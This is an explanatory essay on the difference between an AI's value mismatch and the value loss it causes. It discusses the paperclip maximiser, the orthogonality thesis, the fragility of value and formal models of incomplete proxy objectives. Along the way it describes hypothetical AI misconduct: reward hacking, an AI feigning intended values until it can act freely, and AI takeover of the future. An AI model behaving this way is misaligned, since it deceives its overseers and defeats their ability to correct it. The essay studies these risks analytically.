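# Value mismatch and value destruction in misaligned AI objectives

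## What it means for an AI to have the wrong values and for value to be lost

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only aim is to maximise the number of paperclips, and which is capable enough to achieve it. It is the stock example in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field. The resulting machine has the goal of making paperclips, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

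Some people describe this outcome as the machine destroying everything of value, while others say that it merely values something else and that preferring our tastes to its tastes is parochial. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) presents both views in *Value is Fragile*. His imagined objector dismisses "provincial human values" and pictures a galaxy full of agents nothing like us who take great interest in their own goals. Yudkowsky answers that he would welcome such a galaxy, but that a universe tiled with paperclips would contain no such agents and would be "seriously valueless".

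A machine can both destroy value and value something different from what we value. The first claim is a judgement about an outcome, while the second is a comparison of two sets of aims. The paperclip maximiser's aims differ from ours by stipulation, but whether the world it makes is worthless depends on what that world contains and on how one judges it. People get confused when they treat one claim as proof of the other, and conclude either that a machine with different aims must ruin everything or that nobody has lost anything because its aims are only different.

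### Objectives and goals

An objective is whatever a system works to bring about. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they give the system a simpler proxy objective instead. The objective is misspecified if a system can score well on it without delivering what the designers wanted. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* gives the hypothetical example of an AI that must increase the number of smiles, as a proxy for happiness, and does it by rearranging people's faces. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes real video-game systems that found an exploit and went round in circles indefinitely, collecting reward without playing the game as intended.

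Bostrom's blundering programmers fit this pattern, and many readers think the paperclip story is about a badly chosen instruction. According to the same wiki entry, Yudkowsky mentioned the example first and has since said he meant a different failure, in which humans gave the AI a goal other than making paperclips and its internal processes produced one that looks arbitrary to us. In both versions, the machine ends up with an aim that its makers do not share.

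A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. The Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry edited by Yudkowsky and others, illustrates the difference with an alien who offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. Someone who accepted the offer would plan factories and still eat. For that person, paperclips are an instrumental goal, a means to money or what money buys. A paperclip maximiser would plan in much the same way, but it would want the paperclips for their own sake. It might also do scientific research, or be pleasant to people for a while, if either led to more paperclips later. Behaviour over a short period is therefore poor evidence about an agent's final goals.

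### Why intelligence does not settle the matter

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine clever enough to take over the earth could still care about paperclips. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants can vary independently, so a mind of almost any ability could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allowed some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might be unable to have complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

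The alien's offer also supports the thesis. If people could work out how to make vast numbers of paperclips for money, an agent that wanted the paperclips without being paid would need no further ability to do the same. One should not expect such an agent to give up its goal, either. If it rewrote itself to care about human welfare, it would make fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason not to make the change.

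Dung defends the thesis against two objections. The first is that moral reasoning is like other reasoning, so a machine that surpasses us at everything else will surpass us at ethics. Dung can accept this, because the thesis concerns goals rather than abilities, and a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers ever but not care about acting on their conclusions. The second objection comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. If all three assumptions are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to do right. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards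 the link between judgement and motivation, though Dung thinks that philosophers who hold one of these views are less likely to hold the other.

Dung replies that the link is a rule about which judgements count as sincere. If a machine declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a believer in the link will conclude that the machine was not really making a moral judgement. "This is not comforting," Dung remarks. He leaves open whether developers could train broad real-world competence with just any reward. If they could not, capable systems would have a narrower range of goals than the thesis suggests.

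The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk infer likelihood from possibility and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom did think that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human-like ones, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

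If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI of any intelligence could have aims unlike ours. The thesis doesn't establish how bad that would be, or what paperclips are worth. The machine in the Alignment Forum entry on the thesis, called Clippy, ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them. Clippy doesn't disagree with people about the value of human life, because "better" and "worse" in the human sense play no part in its ranking.

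### Mismatch and loss

Value mismatch is a difference between what an AI aims at and what a specified person or group values. It can exist before the AI has done anything. Value loss is how far an outcome falls below a stated baseline, judged by a stated standard, whatever caused it. Value destruction is the extreme case of loss, in which almost nothing of worth remains by that standard.

A value mismatch is always between an AI's values and someone else's, so a description of one has to say whose. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described the stereotypical bad case as an AI at cross purposes with humanity, one that wants paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. But humanity is not a single operator, and an AI that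 wants exactly what a tyrant wants can still have a very large mismatch with the tyrant's subjects. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that aligned AI with general, human-like abilities would bring a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people.

An AI can have the wrong values without causing any loss of value. Suppose an AI whose only final goal is to acquire paperclips has no power to seize anything, and a firm pays it in paperclips to design bridges. The AI shares none of the firm's goals, yet the firm gets sound bridges cheaply. This arrangement lasts only while the AI can get more paperclips by working than by taking them, so the good outcome is not a reason to trust the AI with more power.

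An AI with the right values can still destroy value through incompetence, which is a more familiar kind of loss. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an AI agent that runs a power grid as its operators want. It does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power cut. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake, and reserve the word "misalignment" for cases where an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They expect severe harm to be much less likely from mistakes than from misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. Better knowledge would have prevented the power cut, but it would not improve the aims of a paperclip maximiser and might well make it more dangerous.

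Some cases are hard to classify as aligned or misaligned. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. He counts the assistant as aligned because the assistant was trying to get what the person wanted and was wrong only about what that was. In the terms above, the final goal matched and the instrumental goal rested on a false belief. Shah and colleagues, however, classify a model as misaligned if it comes out of training honestly believing that its developers are wrong and that some harmful action is good, even though such a model means well by its own standards.

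AI aims and human choices can also destroy value together. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) imagines a man named Bob who is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. He expects it to make his business thrive, but he also suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years, and that their only real aim is for certain businesses to succeed in name. He buys it anyway, and the AIs eventually spend the resources of the universe on a host of thriving 21st-century businesses. This result required both the AIs' odd aims and Bob's willingness to trade away a future that did not belong to him. Grace thinks this is a natural way for an economy to ruin the future, and it is hard to say whose values the outcome expresses.

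### By what standard, and compared with what

A claim that value has been lost needs a standard of value and a baseline for comparison. The standard could be what people prefer now. It could also be their values on reflection, meaning what they would value, by their own judgment, after thinking long and well. A third option is an impartial standard, which does not depend on what any particular group wants. Such a standard might count welfare equally wherever it occurs, including in the AI if the AI is a moral patient (a being whose welfare matters for its own sake).

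An outcome can satisfy people's present preferences and still be seriously flawed by the preferences they would have on reflection. Bostrom (2003) worried about a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people would now call desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing had been permanently lost. He suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how we would judge outcomes if we had deliberated for a very long time with better memories and sharper minds. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *Better Futures* (2025) that people who doubt that there is one correct morality can usually replace it with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. For them, the impartial standard becomes a version of the reflective one.

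Whether a future has lost most of its value depends heavily on the standard used to judge it. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a future full of "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who thinks that only pleasant experience matters may find this future close to ideal, while someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship matter in themselves may find that nearly everything worth having has gone, even though the two agree on every physical fact about it. People can disagree about the present in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries, so even "as good as today" means different things to different people.

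Three baselines are common: today's world, an empty universe, and the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as the one humanity would reach at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If today's world is the baseline, a fair comparison with a long future has to imagine present conditions continuing for just as long.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of the choice. Suppose that, by one fixed standard, the best feasible future is worth 100, today's world is worth 1, and an empty universe is worth 0. An AI then takes control of the future without human consent and creates one worth 2.

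| Baseline | Value of the baseline | The AI-run future, worth 2, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world, continued | 1 | Twice as good |
| Empty universe | 0 | Better by 2 |
| Best feasible future | 100 | 98 per cent of the value lost |

The same future is therefore both a doubling of value and a 98 per cent loss. What remains is worth more than everything in the present world, so the destruction is not total. We can speak of doubling only because the scale has a fixed zero, which is the value of an empty universe.

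Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define what numbers like these mean. A near-ideal future is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-ideal future and early extinction is better than the certainty of the other. They add that not every reasonable moral view allows such comparisons. If extinction leaves an empty universe, a score of 2 means that the AI-run future for certain is exactly as good as a lottery with a 2 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 98 per cent chance of nothing. Many people would refuse that lottery if they could instead keep a world twice as good as this one. If that is their considered preference, they value the AI-run future at more than 2 and should not say that it loses 98 per cent of what was possible. People who think the best future is enormously better than the present can easily claim large percentage losses,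 but those claims are harder to defend when stated as gambles.

Describing a future as having almost no value can also mislead. MacAskill defines an existential catastrophe as a near-total loss of value, and he groups AI takeover with human extinction among the "roughly zero-value" futures. A score of 2 out of 100 might also count as roughly zero, but in a *Better futures discussion thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026, Moorhouse warned against taking such a score to mean "barren" or "hollow". He wrote that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best one could still be wildly better than the world today, and that the joy and discovery in it would be entirely real.

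The scale also runs below zero, because a future with enough suffering is worse than an empty universe. How much suffering that takes again depends on the standard. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering should count about four to ten times as heavily as goods such as happiness. At a weight of four, a future with 40 units of good and 5 of bad is worth 20, far better than today on the scale above. At a weight of ten, the same future is worth minus 10, which is worse than an empty universe.

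## The argument that almost any change to human values loses nearly everything

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that if an AI takes control of the future with goals that do not descend in detail from human ones, nearly everything worth having by human standards will be lost. He says the claim relies on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts, which would take more than a day to summarise, so the short essay gives examples and a conclusion and leaves much of the defence elsewhere.

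1. Human values have many parts, and no simple rule generates them all.
2. Evolution gave humans these values, and other minds, however intelligent, need not share them.
3. Good things come about only where something that values them acts to produce them.
4. For some parts of human values, losing just that one part ruins the whole.

Conclusion: a future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human values will be dull, not wonderfully strange.

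The inheritance has to include what Yudkowsky calls metamorals, which are roughly the standards people use to criticise and revise their moral views. Our descendants could therefore end up with values very unlike ours, provided they reached them in a way we would endorse. He also says that not every loss would be fatal. The premises are only that some losses would ruin everything, but the conclusion covers any failure of detailed inheritance, so the argument also has to assume that a typical failure would include one of the fatal losses.

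### Three omissions

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the human dislike of repetition. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. He thinks this future is a waste, even though every moment of it is excellent. The case supports the view that a future's worth is more than the sum of the worth of its moments.

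Yudkowsky describes another hypothetical mind that wants the feelings humans most enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He calls this mind its own experience machine, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people any experience they like. People want to help their friends as well as feel that they have, and an AI that learned only about the feelings would miss this.

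He then reverses the case by imagining a machine that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He wants to show that impressive activity is worth nothing without someone to experience it. He admitted that he did not know whether such a machine was possible. In 2025, however, he and Nate Soares still listed the idea that a smart enough AI would surely be conscious among common arguments for rushing to build superintelligence, in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

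Someone who thinks that only pleasant experience matters will disagree that all three futures are ruined. They will see the endless replay and the experience machine as great successes, and only the unconscious discoverer as a loss. One reader of Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) saw no reason not to become "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, once we had met our obligations to prevent suffering elsewhere.

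Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as essentials. He thinks that losing any one of them would destroy most of the expected value of the future, but also that we might want to befriend aliens who had evolved only these three. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a good future must inherit human values in detail. If three broad qualities are enough to make aliens worth knowing, a wider range of values could lead to a good future than *Value is Fragile* suggests. He could reply that each quality involves a lot of detail, and his account of boredom is quite intricate.

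### The answer to the cosmopolitan

Yudkowsky describes people who object that human values are provincial as "cosmopolitan", or open to every kind of mind. He answers that this openness is itself a human value, which only some humans hold. A paperclip maximiser does not have it. If nothing in the future cares about variety among minds, nothing will work to bring that variety about.

He says the same about moral progress. Someone designing a better mousetrap may throw out an old design rule because a higher standard favours the change, but throwing out all the rules produces a heap of wood shavings. Improving on present human morals likewise requires a criterion of "better", and he thinks the only physical copy of ours is in human brains.

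This is a good answer to anyone who expects the future to be strange and wonderful by default, but it does not settle what a cosmopolitan should value. The fact that human values exist in human brains does not limit what people can value, and a person can care about the welfare of creatures that share none of her tastes. She can accept everything Yudkowsky says about where her attitude comes from and still think that a galaxy of contented aliens leading repetitive lives is worth a great deal.

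### Complexity and fragility

Complexity of value is the claim that what people care about cannot be reduced to a few simple rules. Fragility of value is the claim that losing even a small part of it could lead to a future most people would find unacceptable. The usual comparison is with a ten-digit telephone number. The number is complex to the extent that it has ten digits to get right, and it is fragile because one wrong digit connects you to a stranger rather than to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

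Something can be complex without being fragile. A large photograph takes millions of numbers to describe, but you can change a thousand of them without anyone noticing. A bicycle lock's combination may have only three digits, yet one wrong digit keeps the lock shut. The telephone comparison makes fragility look obvious because people with similar numbers are not themselves similar. The dispute is over whether human values are more like a telephone number or a photograph.

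The case that human values are complex is fairly strong. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers alignment, uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, such as happiness and freedom. Freedom doesn't reduce to happiness, even though free people are often happier. An AI that cared only about happiness would do best by creating huge numbers of brains and setting them to maximum happiness, without giving them any freedom. The reduction looks plausible in everyday life only because people rarely search very hard for other ways to be happy.

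Yudkowsky's explanation of why a good AI would be difficult to build depends on human values being complex. The orthogonality thesis allows for paperclip maximisers, but *Complexity of value* explains that a good AI might still be easy to build if the right goals were scarcely more complicated than a desire for diamonds. However, he defines complexity by how much data an AI's preferences would have to contain under an important condition, that the AI could not look at humans any further once its makers had finished it. Developers now train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing and feedback, so they don't have to specify human values by hand, even though those values may be as complex as ever.

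### Complex values and simple futures

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, accepts that human values are complex but denies that they must lead to a complex future. He imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium that matters to it far more than anything else. While the alien has no way to do this, it behaves much like anyone else. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the AI fills the universe with orgasmium, even though the alien's values are no simpler than ours.

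Dai suspects that humans may be a little like this alien, in that a galaxy's resources would easily satisfy most of our desires and only a few would keep benefiting from more. Those few would then shape most of the future. Suppose that friendship, art and everything else that stops benefiting from more resources are worth at most 10 in total, while bliss is worth 1 for every galaxy devoted to it. With a thousand galaxies, an AI that cared only about bliss would leave out nearly every part of human values but still achieve about 99 per cent of the possible value.

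That calculation adds the values together, and Dai says his suggestion depends on this. If bliss counts only in a life that also contains friendship, the two values multiply, and an AI that leaves out friendship achieves nothing of value. The omissions in Yudkowsky's examples fit this multiplicative pattern better. Contact with reality is more a condition for love, discovery and other things to have worth than a separate good. But this reply depends on how human values actually combine, which we cannot infer from their complexity. Dai was unsure which of our values would continue to require more resources, and thought that underestimating complexity was arguably the greater danger.

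### Would every capable mind get bored?

Boredom, or something like it, seems a good candidate for a value that any intelligent agent would acquire. An agent that learns has to divide its effort between exploring (trying new options) and exploiting (using the best option it knows). If it never explores, it may be stuck with a poor method forever.

In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky argues that human boredom is one way of exploring, but not the most efficient. People do not mind repeating very basic activities such as breathing, or very general ones such as thinking. They want a steady supply of novelty in activities between these extremes, and they want it for its own sake, even when it teaches them nothing useful. Evolution gave people this desire because it had useful effects, but the desire persists without them, just as people enjoy sex while using birth control.

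A paperclip maximiser would explore only for the sake of paperclips. Early on, it would put many resources into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As the search yielded less, it would move those resources into production and use the best known method over and over. Yudkowsky thinks even evolved aliens might lack our kind of boredom. Perhaps all of them would play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, while unconscious machines looked for a better one.

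Some critics think he underrates the need to explore. They point out that fruit flies and the coast guard both search by Lévy flight, a pattern of many short moves with an occasional long one, and take this as evidence that good searchers converge on similar methods. Human boredom would then be a rough version of the best method, and a superintelligence would have a better version. The supply of problems might also be endless, since mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can solve certain classes of problem.

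But a problem can remain unsolved forever without being worth working on. Where people have computed perfect play, it also tends to be less interesting than imperfect play. Computers have worked out the best moves for chess positions with few pieces left, and these moves often baffle human players and illustrate none of the ideas that make chess enjoyable. Yudkowsky's prediction is less secure if the AI has rivals, because rivals keep changing the task, which keeps exploration worthwhile.

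If the critics are right about exploration, the future would be less repetitive than Yudkowsky expects, but that alone would not make it good. A machine might invent new factory methods forever with nobody conscious to find them interesting.

A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* raised a different objection, that people vary in how much novelty they want. Some happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times, while others need each new *Final Fantasy*. If human tastes differ this much, an AI with a slightly different taste for novelty would not ruin the future; to do that, it would have to lack anything like boredom.

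### Good things that nobody aimed at

The premise that valuable things appear only where something aims at them is false if taken literally. Evolution has no aims, yet it produced creatures who love their children. Yudkowsky himself credits our values to evolution's "morally miraculous stupidity". He doesn't think this was luck that needs explaining, because we judge the result by the values evolution gave us.

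The premise is more plausible for a future in which one powerful agent puts nearly all matter and energy to its own uses. Birdsong would then survive only if the agent wanted it or had no better use for the forest. Formal models of incomplete objectives make this idea precise by assuming that the goods an objective omits compete for resources with the goods it includes.

So the argument depends partly on how much power the AI has. An AI with odd values that runs one company among many leaves room for good things it does not care about, but it may not if it controls everything.

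### Can one flaw ruin everything?

Moorhouse and MacAskill give the most developed recent support for the idea that omitting a single value can be fatal. They suggest that the value of the future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, in which case a zero for any factor makes the total zero. Their example is a future that consists almost wholly of identical lives, each as good as a life can be. If diversity matters, that future could lose almost all its value. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about boredom.

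They also describe a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below about 0.034. A future can therefore do fairly well on most factors and still be worth little compared with the best possible one.

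The same kind of model treats small errors more gently, at least if there are few factors. The following figures are simple arithmetic.

| State of the factors | Average of the factors | Product of the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors, one missing and the rest perfect | 0.80 | 0 |
| Five factors, each at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Fifty factors, each at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

If the parts of human value multiply together, an AI that gets each of five parts slightly wrong keeps about three quarters of the value. With fifty parts, the same slight error in each loses more than nine tenths of it. Complexity therefore matters, but only if the parts multiply in this way and the AI gets most of them a little wrong.

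Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a less bleak conclusion than Yudkowsky. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, free to live almost as they like, and argue that it might still fall far short of the best feasible future. Treating value as a product of factors can support the claim that a future loses much of the value of the best one, but a universe whose loss nobody would mourn requires a factor near zero.

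### Noseless faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples all set some component of value to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. She thinks smaller errors are the relevant kind when developers train an AI on a lot of data to imitate something. By the same reasoning, she says, one could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks typical. Yet AI systems learned to draw faces, and almost none of the portraits on a well-known website of generated faces were obviously malformed, though she once saw one with neon green goo for a face.

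In her view, an adult who tries to write down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing from memory might leave out the nose. She guesses that writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009, and that people remembered the conclusion without revising it for deep learning, in which a system learns patterns from examples.

Grace then asks how far a trained AI's values would be from the ones its developers intended. A limited number of examples will leave some error, but more data would shrink it. She also says she cannot describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice or cared a little more about satisfaction relative to joy. She makes one large exception, for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until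 it is free to act on its own. Training might produce such a system by accident, and its real values could be almost anything, so the accuracy of face generators would not be reassuring in that case.

The best reply to the face analogy is that drawing a typical face is a different task from finding the best possible future. A face generator imitates its training examples, but an AI that acts on a learned standard of value may search for whatever scores highest by that standard. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and strange patterns. For this reason, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes hard optimisation in his definition of value fragility. Grace's defenders answer that nobody has to use an AI this way, and that image generators work well because they stay close to realistic examples.

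The two cases also differ in how well people can judge the results. People notice at once when a face is wrong, but they are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan will lead to a good future, so their feedback could teach an AI to produce plans that merely look good. It is also unclear what counts as a small error. Two ideas of a good life might seem almost identical to a person but be far apart in an AI's representation of the world, or the reverse.

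Grace's objection succeeds against the inference that typical mistakes would be fatal because some omissions would be. The examples in *Value is Fragile* do not show that a trained AI would make such omissions, and AI's success in learning what faces look like is some evidence that it would not. That success is weaker evidence about an AI that optimises hard, or one that has learned what people value but does not pursue it.

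### What the argument cannot do without

The argument could hold even if human values were simple. If they included one indispensable part, an AI that lacked it would still ruin the future, just as one wrong digit keeps a bicycle lock shut. Complexity makes people more likely to omit something when they write values down, but it doesn't make the omission worse. The argument doesn't depend on the story about evolution either. An AI that lacks boredom would do the same damage whether the cause was its lack of an evolutionary past or bad training.

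The argument needs at least one part of human values whose loss would destroy nearly all of the future's value, and a reason to expect real AI systems to lose it. Yudkowsky makes a reasonable case that such parts exist, at least for people who want more from the future than pleasure. He gives much less reason to think a trained system would lose one, and Grace's objection has force here.

The argument also assumes that the error lasts. If people can still correct an AI as its influence grows, a mistake in its values may do little harm. An AI whose values left out boredom, but which asked permission before doing anything irreversible, would have to ask people before making them repeat the same experience forever, and they could refuse.

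## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

*Value is Fragile* relies on the idea that good things disappear unless something aims at them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn a version of this idea into a mathematical model to work out when an incomplete objective leaves people worse off overall. They compare the designers of AI systems to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His wish left out everything else he needed, and he starved when his food turned to gold.

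### The model

The model describes the world with L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People want more of every attribute. The true objective is a utility function that gives the overall worth of any combination of attributes.

Resources are limited. Raising any attribute uses some of them, so past a certain point people can have more of one attribute only by accepting less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

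People in the model cannot change the world themselves, so they give a robot a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes (J < L). The robot starts from the present state and keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as resources allow. The proxy does not reward the robot for either harming or protecting the attributes it omits. It need not contain any other error, and may weigh the attributes it includes exactly as people would.

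By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. To see why, suppose the robot had finished while some omitted attribute was still above its floor. It could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the robot could not have finished. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the point informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), writing that an optimiser will often set the variables its objective leaves out "to extreme values". In this model the extreme is always the floor, because more of any attribute takes more resources.

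The proof of Theorem 1 does not use the true objective, so the theorem does not establish whether the final state is bad. For example, someone might have 100 pounds spread across four bank accounts and care only about the total. A robot told to maximise the first two accounts will move all the money into them, and the owner will be no poorer.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the final state is bad. For any level of utility, however low, a robot that fully optimises the proxy will end at or below that level if the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough, whichever attributes the proxy names. This holds only if, for every level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. The bank accounts fail this test if they allow unlimited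 overdrafts, because the owner could move a million pounds from one account to another and still have £100 in total.

The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Among the feasible states that reach the chosen level of utility, one has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute can fall further, the robot can reduce it slightly to raise the proxy score. The new state's utility must be below the chosen level, because its proxy score is higher than that of any feasible state that reaches that level.

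The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. As the robot puts more resources into the attributes in its proxy, each further unit adds less to utility, while the omitted attributes keep falling. Eventually people lose more from each further unit than they gain, but the robot continues because its proxy includes only the gains.

The conclusion of Theorem 2 depends on its condition about floors, the lowest levels to which things can fall. The number of bird species in a forest can't fall below zero, while a community's wellbeing can fall past indifference into misery. The floor also depends on what the AI can do. A system that ranks social media posts can make a community quarrelsome, but it probably can't starve its members. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect unlimited harm from a system with limited power.

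### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Because of the squaring, each further increase in an attribute takes more resources than the last. Raising one from 1 to 2 takes 3 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 takes 15. The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total utility of 20.

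The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. At first the robot raises the total by giving up some diversity and wellbeing, which are plentiful, for larger gains in revenue and engagement. If it keeps the values within each pair equal, it reaches the best possible state, with all four at 5 and a total of 20. But it then keeps making the same trade, and if no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.07 each and diversity and wellbeing at zero. The final total is 14.1, which is 71 per cent of the best and lower than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, utility also rises, levels off and then falls, and it ends lower than it started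 whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

If all four attributes had started at 3, for a total of 12, the same final state would have been an improvement by the designers' own standard, even though diversity and wellbeing would have vanished.

The result changes much more if we multiply the attributes instead of adding them. The best state is still 5 of each attribute, which is now worth 625, and the robot's final state is worth 0. The robot does the same thing in both cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not discuss the product, but the reasoning behind Theorem 1 still applies because it depends only on the proxy.

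Changing the floors also changes the result. In the last row of the table, each unit by which an attribute falls below zero frees one unit of resources. Squaring the attributes would not work there, because the square of a negative number is positive, so a fall below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

| Floor under the two omitted attributes | Each named attribute ends at | Sum (best possible: 20) | Product (best possible: 625) |
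|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 | 369 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 49 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.1 | 0 |
| −50 | 10 | −80 | Not meaningful |

With floors at −50, revenue and engagement together rise by 18 from the original starting point, while diversity and wellbeing together fall by 114, more than six times as much. The product is not meaningful here, because multiplying two large negative numbers gives a large positive one.

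The value mismatch is the same in every row because the proxy always includes the same two of the four attributes and omits the other two. The value loss, however, ranges from 6 per cent of the best sum to an outcome far worse than nothing. Knowing what an AI's objective omits is therefore not enough to predict how much value will be lost. The loss also depends on how the attributes combine and how far the neglected ones can fall.

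### Partial neglect

The robot in this model gives omitted attributes no weight. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) consider an agent that responds partly to its evaluators and partly to its designers' real aims, which it has absorbed to some degree. Their model adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. Wang and Huang find that the agent puts too little effort into the qualities its evaluators miss, but that it still puts some effort into every quality if the first bit of effort on each is productive enough.

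The recommender fits their model if each attribute equals the square root of the effort that goes into it. If the agent gives diversity and wellbeing half the weight they deserve, they end at about 3.2 each, while revenue and engagement end at about 6.3 each. The sum of the four attributes is then 95 per cent of its maximum, and their product is 64 per cent of its maximum. If the agent gives diversity and wellbeing only a tenth of the proper weight, the sum is still 77 per cent of its maximum, but the product drops to 4 per cent. Partial concern for the omitted attributes therefore preserves a lot of value if value is the sum of the attributes, but slight concern preserves very little if value is their product.

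Omitted attributes may also survive because they help produce the attributes that the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that lowering any attribute always frees resources. But some tasks are complements, meaning that effort on one makes another easier, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes in its review of the economic literature. If users who trust each other have better conversations, a robot that maximises the quality of engagement has a reason not to reduce their trust. Wang and Huang give the example of reasoning, which can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so an evaluator who checks only accuracy also gets some coherence. They conclude that such links reduce but do not eliminate the neglect of unmeasured qualities, unless every unmeasured quality is perfectly correlated with the measured ones.

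Wang and Huang also argue that objectives will leave out more as AI agents use more tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that matter, and ten tools form 45 pairs while a hundred form 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities that evaluators check falls towards zero. They reject the idea that one overall score could cover everything, on the grounds that a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This is unconvincing, because the true objective also produces a single number, and an agent that maximised it would neglect nothing. Whether a score leaves something out depends on which qualities affect it. A longer list of omissions also doesn't necessarily mean a greater loss, since some of the omitted qualities may matter little or have high floors.

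### Do human values add or multiply?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's suggestion that the value of the future is a product of factors corresponds to the last column of the table. In the Forethought toy model with five random factors, the best one in a thousand futures scores about 0.48, and most fall far short of that. But a single missing factor makes few of them nearly worthless, since the chance that at least one of the five falls below 0.01 is only about 5 per cent.

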